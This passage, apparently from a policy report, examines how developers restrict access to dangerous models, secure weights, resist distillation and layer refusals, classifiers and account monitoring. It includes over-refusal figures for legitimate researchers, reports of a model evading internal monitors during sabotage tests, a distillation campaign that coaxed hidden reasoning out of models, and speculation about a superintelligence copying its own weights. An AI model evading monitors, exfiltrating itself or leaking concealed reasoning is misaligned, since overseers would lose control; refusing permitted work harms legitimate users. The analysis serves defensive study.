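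A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a program since an authorised person signed it, but the program may have contained a flaw from the start. Wang and colleagues want to make the enforcement program simple enough to test exhaustively, but their prototype runs it on the Linux operating system, which is far larger and much harder to check completely.

Their experiments are small. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to plan routes across simple maps without entering blocked squares. Alone, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the enforcement program rejected illegal moves and prompted it to try again, it succeeded every time. In other tests, the device did not load the program or the rules after the researchers had altered them. The mechanism works against ordinary mistakes and simple tampering, but none of the tests involved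 an opponent more capable than its designers.

The approach suits a car because a car accepts few kinds of command and engineers can calculate a safe steering angle. A superintelligence that designed vaccines would produce long instructions for a laboratory. A rule that separated the safe designs from the dangerous ones would need to capture about as much virology as the system had used to write them. A simpler rule could prevent the system from operating the laboratory's equipment itself, but the people who received its instructions could still carry them out.

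## How is a dangerous model kept out of the wrong hands?

Even a model in a perfect sandbox has to give its answers to somebody, so the developer must decide who may receive them. The developer must also guard the model weights, because anyone who copies them no longer needs the developer's permission to use the model.

### When a developer restricts access

Developers tie these restrictions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

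In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

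A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could already do damage at that stage.

OpenAI allows three kinds of argument that a model is safe from malicious users: that they can't get dangerous help from it, that monitors would catch them in time, or that the people with access would not misuse it. OpenAI calls the last "trust-based access". Because this argument is about people, a smarter model does not in itself weaken it, though each mistake about a person does more harm.

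### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered $100 million in free use.

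Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to security researchers. The software developer Simon Willison discusses its reasons in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In an earlier experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model did so 181 times. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but he thought the caution was justified here. Maintainers of widely used free software had been saying publicly for weeks that they were suddenly receiving accurate AI-generated reports of flaws.

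Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations to the project in June, in more than 15 countries. Many of them run power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, so it chose them largely for the damage an attack on them could do. It assessed their trustworthiness separately, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

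By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. This limits how much a wider programme can achieve, because more users would find flaws faster than anybody could fix them. The backlog also creates a new risk, since a list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing.

### Unauthorised users on the first day

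Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source.

Vetting can still limit access to a dangerous model. A handful of unauthorised users is far fewer than the millions who might have had the model after a public release, and a developer can cut off their access once it finds out. But a short list of customers can include a large number of people. Suppose 200 organisations each let 50 employees use a model, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or for money. By the formula for many users, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 63%. Cutting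 the number of employees with access from 50 to 5 in each organisation would reduce it to about 10%.

A few weeks of stolen access to a model that finds software flaws might lead to some break-ins, but the same access to a superintelligence might be enough to design a weapon or build another powerful system. Vetting would then have to prevent leaks altogether, because closing them afterward would be too late.

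### Identity checks, keys and contracts

OpenAI vets security professionals for a programme called Daybreak. According to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, an article by the trade outlet it-daily, applicants must verify their identity, protect their accounts with extra measures, accept continuous monitoring and sign a legally binding agreement. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can build the programme's models into their own products, but their customers do not automatically get direct access.

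Daybreak has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially to find flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

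OpenAI created the tiers because many of the defenders it wanted to help faced high refusal rates under ordinary safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In tests, the first specialised model in the Red tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of requests related to advanced security work, including requests about bypassing login checks. Such a model will do little to stop someone who gains access with a stolen identity.

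Applicants' identities are easier to check than their intentions. A security tester with a hospital's permission to break into its network may send the same requests as a criminal without it. The developer could ask the hospital, but would have to do so for each job, which takes time. Contracts mostly deter people with a business or a reputation to lose. They would not deter the few people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", so the scheme depends on refusing those people access or on monitors noticing what they do.

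### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI withheld some of the functions of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

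Two days later, OpenAI began to release it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited number of Daybreak organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers.

The two approaches fail in different ways. A criminal who wanted to use Mythos Preview in April had to get into a vetted organisation's account or find another way to reach the model. A criminal who wants Astra's cyber skills can buy an ordinary subscription, but then has to defeat the refusals and monitors that block their use. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model's other abilities, but also lets far more people look for a way around the safeguards.

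In November, OpenAI returned to a short list of approved users for its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model outperforms Astra on most security tasks and that only a few approved Daybreak Red customers could use it at first. Researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. This was more than five times as many as in a similar study in July with an earlier model. OpenAI also says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set, which should help prevent accidents, but an attacker would set different limits.

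The companies' practices have become more alike. They now usually offer a guarded version of a model to the public and a less guarded one to approved users. Shao notes that Google now gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on cyber work, and that Glasswing members can do things that Anthropic's public models might block.

### Who is left out, and who decides

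Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, at most about one in a thousand of those. A small hospital benefits indirectly when its software supplier repairs a flaw, but nobody examines the programs that the hospital's own staff wrote. Anthropic plans to admit more organisations for specific defensive tasks. But in June it would not offer the same abilities to everyone, because it did not have safeguards that were both strong and precise enough, and knew of no other developer that did.

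It also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Keeping defenders off the access list makes sense only while attackers don't have an equally capable model, because once they do, defenders without access are worse off than their attackers.

At present, companies mostly decide who gets on the list and when a model is safe enough to release. In OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint the group's members and can make decisions without it. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

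A company can also change its own rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework said the company would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, and it paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Two weeks later, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI had set the standard itself and stood to profit from the release.

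Governments can also intervene, though the one large example was clumsy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The order gave no details, but Anthropic believed that somebody had shown officials a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the method found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

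The episode shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but has to cut off everyone if it can't separate one group of users from another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a developer cut off fewer users next time, though nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Cutting off foreign users would take the model away from a hospital abroad that relies on it for defence, and still leave it available to criminals at home.

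### Why theft of the weights is worse

The safeguards described so far depend on the model staying on computers that the developer or its partners control. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the programs that screen requests, and can train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can't take the copy back, and the thief may sell it.

A model's weights are a large file, so the defender has a little time to detect a theft while they are being copied. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, copying it over a connection that carries a billion bits a second takes about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits the outgoing connection to 10 million bits a second, copying takes more than nine days. Sending plain text to users requires much less capacity. At about 400 bytes a second for each user, the slower connection could serve about 3,000 people at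 once. That would be enough for a small group of vetted users, but a company with millions of customers would need many such connections, and a thief could use any of them to copy the weights.

The most widely used scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

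| Security level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. A developer that blocks 37 of them can still have its model weights stolen by a thief who uses the remaining one. Irregular is a security company that works on this problem, and its chief executive co-wrote the report.

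Outsiders don't know where the leading developers stand on this scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that this is "not publicly stated anywhere" before giving her own estimate. For High models, OpenAI's framework requires that employees get only the access their jobs need, that more than one person approve changes to critical systems, that staff watch for intrusions around the clock, and that outside auditors check the controls regularly. These practices are sensible, but outsiders can't tell from the list which attackers they would stop.

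No existing company appears to have reached the highest level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort in the United States to reach it. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. A superintelligence would need this level of security, because several states would presumably make stealing it their top priority.

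AI also makes the lower levels less reliable. Nevo warns that models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A criminal gang with a model as good as Mythos Preview might attack as skilfully as a state agency did a few years ago. A company at SL3 would then be vulnerable to the criminals that SL3 is supposed to stop. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, and can start earlier because they get the newest models first.

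### Insiders, and knowledge that is not in a file

An employee may already have the passwords that an outside spy would have to steal. The main defence is to stop anyone from copying the weights alone, for instance by requiring two people to approve any large transfer. This works as long as a spy can recruit only one of them. If each of 100 employees independently had a 1% chance of being disloyal, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that two randomly chosen approvers both were. This calculation is too optimistic if a disloyal employee can choose the other approver, or if a government can pressure both.

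A superintelligence working inside the company might try to copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere, or persuade an engineer to do it. A second approver and a slow connection would obstruct it for the same reasons they obstruct a human insider. These safeguards would be weaker if the company let AI agents approve each other's transfers.

Guarding a model's weights does not protect what people know about how to make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the approach of the weights report to this knowledge, identifying 44 kinds of attack and proposing five levels of security. The knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation or through a glance at a screen. A rival who learned the methods would still need chips and time to train a model.

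### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, somebody sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to answer in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the original model the "teacher" and the copy the "student". Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is "adversarial" when a company does it to another company's model without permission.

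The student is an imperfect copy and may lack abilities that its maker's questions did not cover. The maker still needs computers to train it. But he does not have to train it to refuse dangerous requests, so the student may have the teacher's skills without comparable safeguards.

The most useful material is the model's reasoning, the notes it writes while working through a problem, because they show the student model how to reach an answer. OpenAI hides most of this reasoning from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an organised attempt to get at it. The operators got the models themselves to reveal the hidden reasoning in a readable form, without breaking into a database or defeating the encryption.

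According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI first noticed a small amount of activity from the attack on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. With so few prompts per user, a limit on each account's usage would have caught almost nobody, so OpenAI had to recognise a pattern across thousands of accounts.

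OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but published no evidence for this. Anthropic had disclosed more of its reasons in an earlier case, reporting in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges, using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed such accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, and one network ran more than 20,000 at the same time. In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of those companies' strategy. According to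 eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique.

A short list of vetted customers makes this harder, because 16 million exchanges would be difficult to hide among 200 organisations. Hiding them would still be possible, since they would average 80,000 per organisation, and a company scanning all its software might legitimately send that many.

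### Can developers prevent distillation?

Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, is pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Developers have reported large improvements since he wrote it in July. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If that is right, a copier would need 10 to 100 times as many requests to get the same amount. That would be a serious obstacle for a small company, but less of one for a large company with state support.

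In November, OpenAI reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that its testers had extracted hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts with GPT-6 Astra, but in only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei (2026) gives these figures in a commentary, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, and also describes an experiment behind OpenAI's policy. OpenAI trained student models on programming and security work, and those that saw the exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries, even after a little further training by trial and error.

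Hiding the exact reasoning may achieve less than this suggests. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a copier could keep training the student model. When they trained the students further by trial and error, some defences that had looked effective failed. After this training, data that any customer could easily obtain had improved the students' reasoning as much as the full hidden notes had.

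The amount of further training may partly explain why the two results conflict. OpenAI used only a little, whereas a serious competitor would use as much as it could. If so, hiding the reasoning delays the spread of the ability but does not prevent it. Javaheri and colleagues think that defences could work better if they examined whole batches of requests instead of protecting each answer separately. The July campaign used four prompts per user, which is a good reason to try this.

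A superintelligence might be harder to distil, since a much weaker student model may not be able to learn everything its answers contain. But it could also write excellent training material for the student. Someone trying to copy it might even skip distillation and ask it how to build a better model.

### The price in time and openness

These measures slow developers down. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It also stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. If a company expects its rivals to catch up in 6 to 12 months, each month of delay uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of its lead. This gives every developer a reason to declare its safeguards sufficient slightly before they are.

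Safeguards against misuse reduce customers' privacy and make the service less reliable. Anthropic began keeping data from Fable users for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and admitted that this had real drawbacks with customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. The US agencies advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier learns less. A customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous if he was using them to repair a hospital's software.

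Hiding the reasoning from customers can also weaken oversight of the model. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise agents that work on their own, because it often contains the earliest sign of a problem. OpenAI still runs automated monitors on Astra's reasoning, but a customer may notice a mistake that a general monitor would miss, since the customer knows which databases the agent was supposed to leave alone.

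## How is a model stopped from helping a user do harm?

Suppose a man who wants to start an epidemic has an ordinary subscription to a frontier model. His attempts to grow a respiratory virus keep failing, so he asks the model what he is doing wrong. A vaccine researcher might ask the same question in the same words, so the developer has to stop the man without knowing which of them is asking.

Developers use several safeguards one after another, a strategy called defence in depth. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five current practices. Developers filter the training data and train the model further to behave safely. Before release, they test the model, which helps them decide how strong the other safeguards must be. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and control access to it, for instance by limiting some functions to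 vetted users.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The developer can remove harmful material from the text a model learns from before training it. A model trained on virology papers, for example, may be better at harmful biology. Without those papers, the model may be unable to explain why a user's experiment is failing. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works against some unwanted abilities, and that it seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow kind of behaviour. Filtering also gives some protection after a model's weights have left the developer's computers.

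Deciding what to remove is difficult. Nobody can read the whole collection, which is in many languages, and automatic filters make mistakes. A passage about how a virus spreads may help both someone planning an epidemic and someone trying to prevent one. Finer filters help with part of the problem. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, removing individual tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text) works better than removing whole documents.

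Developers can also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that many of these methods mask the knowledge instead of removing it. Even if a method did remove it, a vaccine researcher and a user intending harm would get the same model without that knowledge, unless the developer trained a second one for people it trusted.

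A model that can search the web may find the papers its developer removed from its training data. A superintelligence might not need them, since it could work out much of the missing virology from chemistry and general biology. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove so much science that the system would be of little use in medicine.

### Training the model to refuse

If the model knows the answer, the next safeguard is training it to refuse. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests if the people who rate its answers during training prefer refusals to those requests. Some users then look for wordings that get an answer anyway. In adversarial training, developers produce such attempts themselves and train the model to handle them properly. They need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so Bengio and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse.

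OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much this training can achieve. OpenAI used AI models to write requests meant to get around its earlier models' refusals, then sent the same requests to newer models. The table gives the share of these requests that each model refused.

| Model | Cyberattacks | High-risk biology | Severe-risk biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 5.8% | 10.3% |
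| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 73.8% | 73.0% |

These figures are for the models alone, without the other safeguards. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because the attackers had designed the requests to defeat its predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse a far larger share of the dangerous requests that people ordinarily send. But half of the requests in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

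Later the same month, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They are less capable than Astra but also refuse less reliably, so a criminal has no reason to use Astra if one of them is capable enough.

A user can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because the model may refuse some requests every time, and a user may learn from each refusal. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* said that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. That figure is only a rough guide to what the man could achieve, because it is older than Astra and comes from a discussion of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model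 reads.

Red-teaming, in which people with permission attack a model to find its weaknesses, still finds failures in the safeguards of the newest models.

### Classifiers on requests, answers and internal signals

If the man finds a wording that the model accepts, classifiers, which are separate programs, can still block the answer. OpenAI checks every conversation with Astra in two stages. A fast classifier looks for any connection to cyberattacks or to biological or chemical weapons. If it finds one, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Conversations about cooking or homework normally don't reach the second stage.

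This second stage is stricter than the model's own refusals. OpenAI gives help with a failing respiratory virus experiment as an example of what it restricts, so this stage should stop the man even if Astra would have answered. It would also stop the researcher, unless her institution had vetted access.

For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while another program checks it, and resumes if the check finds nothing wrong. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

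Checking everything takes computing power, so companies have a reason to check less. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that combining classifiers with probes, which read a model's internal signals, can reduce errors and greatly reduce the computing power needed. However, Bengio and colleagues do not consider methods that read internal signals reliable enough, and they note that attackers can design requests to defeat ordinary filters.

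Classifiers can block harmful requests that a model would not refuse on its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked the successor to GPT-6 Astra for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

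The classifiers made up for a failure in the model's training, which is the purpose of defence in depth. But a newer model had lost a protection that its predecessor had, and an outside tester had to report it. If nobody had tested the model separately from the classifiers, OpenAI would have believed its users had two layers of protection when they had only one.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose that a dangerous request must get past three layers, and that each layer misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through is

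0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If they all miss the same requests, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between, and even a small overlap in what they miss matters. Suppose each layer still misses 10% of dangerous requests, but 1% of requests get past all three and the layers fail independently on the rest. Then about 1.07% of dangerous requests get through, more than ten times as many as with full independence. Adding a fourth layer that misses the same 1% could not bring the figure below 1%. An attacker will also look for requests that get past every layer, so their success rate may be much higher than the average.

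OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and its later checks on accounts "to decorrelate our safeguards". If one program has learned something wrong, the others should be less likely to share the error. The separation helps less if a user convincingly poses as a vaccine researcher, because the model and the classifiers would all be judging the same false story.

SecureBio tested Astra with the model's safeguards on, which gives some idea of how well the layers work together. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17.1% that Astra didn't refuse is far above the 0.1% in the illustration. However, SecureBio chose the requests, and OpenAI may permit some of them on purpose. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also noted that the answers a model does give can vary greatly in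 how dangerous they are.

### Patterns across conversations and accounts

OpenAI expects that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated advice, fitted to their own mistakes, over many steps. It therefore worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. If the person needs 50 harmful answers, and each has an independent 90% chance of going undetected, the chance that all 50 go undetected is about 0.5%.

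A user's requests may look harmless one at a time, and he may spread them over several conversations or accounts, so detecting misuse depends on connecting them. OpenAI therefore scores the risk of whole accounts. If an account's score passes a threshold, automated systems, and sometimes a person, examine it more closely. The company can then give the monitors more of the user's history or make the model refuse a wider range of requests.

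Some users reach the model through another company's product, so thousands of people may appear to the developer as one customer. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. But developers don't see what a user asks a competitor's model, so someone seeking to do harm could divide his questions between models from different developers.

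A second problem is that malicious users are so rare. Suppose that one user in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. The share of flags that are right is

(0.95 × 0.000001) / (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00095

With 700 million users, the classifier would flag 665 of the 700 malicious ones and about 700,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. At ten minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about 14,600 eight-hour days to check them all.

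A second classifier makes this more manageable. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms 632 of the malicious users and only about 700 innocent ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags are right. However, the two classifiers together miss 68 malicious users, compared with 35 for the first alone. If the second classifier makes the same mistakes as the first, it will also confirm the innocent users the first one flagged.

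The real proportions are unknown. Malicious people might be much more common than one in a million among those who ask about growing viruses, in which case a larger share of the flags would be correct. But the example shows why a developer can't simply ban everyone a classifier flags.

### Suspension and referral to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after a conversation is flagged for possible violence. Trained staff read the conversation in context and decide whether the user has broken the rules or may be about to hurt somebody. If the offence justifies a ban, the company closes all the user's accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal the ban.

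The company investigates the most serious cases further, with help from specialists in mental health and behaviour. It notifies the police if the conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others. It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a date, since few people planning violence would put all three in a chat.

A ban can interrupt a long project, but the man keeps the answers he already has. He may also return with a new account, as the people copying Anthropic's models did within hours. Referring him to the police can achieve more, because they, unlike a software company, can search a laboratory. But his conversations may contain only questions about a virus, which are weak evidence of a crime, so the account reviewers would need some other sign of what he intended.

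### What legitimate users lose

Safeguards meant to stop a malicious user can also block a vaccine researcher's harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, and Astra wrongly refused 2.2%. SecureBio, which tested the safeguards together, found a larger increase, from 1% to 4.7%. Across all subjects, however, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. The extra refusals therefore seem to affect mainly people who work in fields that OpenAI considers dangerous.

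Safeguards hinder legitimate work, most clearly in security. A technician at a hospital may need to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw before his managers will pay to repair it. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% for users with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier of vetted access. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A criminal who has found a way past the safeguards can therefore get more help with this work than a technician without vetted access.

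OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wants. It can loosen them later, but only if it notices that they are blocking too much. A refused user may just give up or go to another company, whereas a successful attack would make the news. Companies may therefore learn much less about unnecessary refusals than about answers that did harm.

Monitoring also reduces people's privacy. Programs scan all the conversations, and staff read some of the ones they flag. In the illustration, almost every flagged person was innocent. The researcher's conversations might contain unpublished results or details about patients, and she couldn't find out whether a stranger had read them. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see, and requires them to work in secure systems and keep the material confidential. These rules reduce the harm from each mistake but not the number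 of mistakes. Being wrongly reported to the police would be much worse for the researcher than having a question refused.

Protecting privacy weakens monitoring. A developer that deletes conversations quickly can't connect a user's question in March with another in May. It may also be unable to justify its decisions. For example, OpenAI promises some business customers that it will not keep their data, so when its monitor for misaligned behaviour stops one of their tasks, the company can't always give them a detailed explanation.

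AI safety researchers can lose access too. Bengio and colleagues note that enforcement may hinder useful research, since a researcher testing a safeguard behaves much like someone trying to defeat it. They also find little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Could people recognise harmful help from a superintelligence?

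Every layer after data filtering depends on recognising that an answer is harmful. Experts can do this for today's models, at least when they have time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. An experienced doctor would need time and care to judge a model's advice on whether she should take a particular blood thinner.

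A superintelligence's work could be far harder to judge. Suppose the man asks it for a harmless virus to carry a vaccine, and adds requirements that would also make the virus useful as a weapon. The answer might be a design hundreds of pages long, based on biology that nobody has published. A reviewer could confirm that it looked like a vaccine, but might not be able to tell what else it would do. Reviewers also often trust automated systems more than they should, a tendency that Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. It would probably grow if the superintelligence were nearly always right.

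The superintelligence might fully understand what the design could do. Its own refusal would then be a more capable safeguard than any external one. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants external safeguards because they do not trust the system's behaviour.

A developer could use a second model to review a superintelligence's work. A copy of the superintelligence might share the original's faults and fail along with it, while a weaker but better understood model might miss things. There were early signs of this problem in OpenAI's tests. Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Those tests concerned a model acting against its developer, but a criminal who controlled a superintelligence could give it the same instruction.

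Activation classifiers might avoid part of the difficulty. If harmful work produced a recognisable pattern inside the system, a classifier could detect it without anyone understanding the answer. But to train the classifier, people would need examples of a superintelligence's work that someone had reliably labelled as harmful or harmless.

Safeguards that examine the user, such as vetted access, should last longer. The man might still say something revealing, or have a history that makes his request suspicious. But monitors would have less to observe. A novice who needs 50 answers from a current model gives them 50 chances to notice him. If a superintelligence could plan the whole project from one request, they would have only one chance, and under the earlier assumption he would escape notice 90% of the time.

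Someone who got a dangerous design from an AI would still have to obtain the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and screen the sequences ordered, whichever AI designed them. A superintelligence might design a sequence that is on no list of dangerous ones, or help the user disguise the order. SecureBio tested how well a version of Astra without safeguards could plan to evade such screening. It scored 0.728, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts were unsure whether that plan would work in practice.

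## What if someone else builds or releases an equal system?

Even if one developer guards its flaw-finding model perfectly, a criminal can use an equally capable one that another company sells with weaker safeguards or lets anyone download. One developer's containment therefore only delays misuse. The value of that delay depends on how soon others catch up and on what people do before then.

### A lead of months

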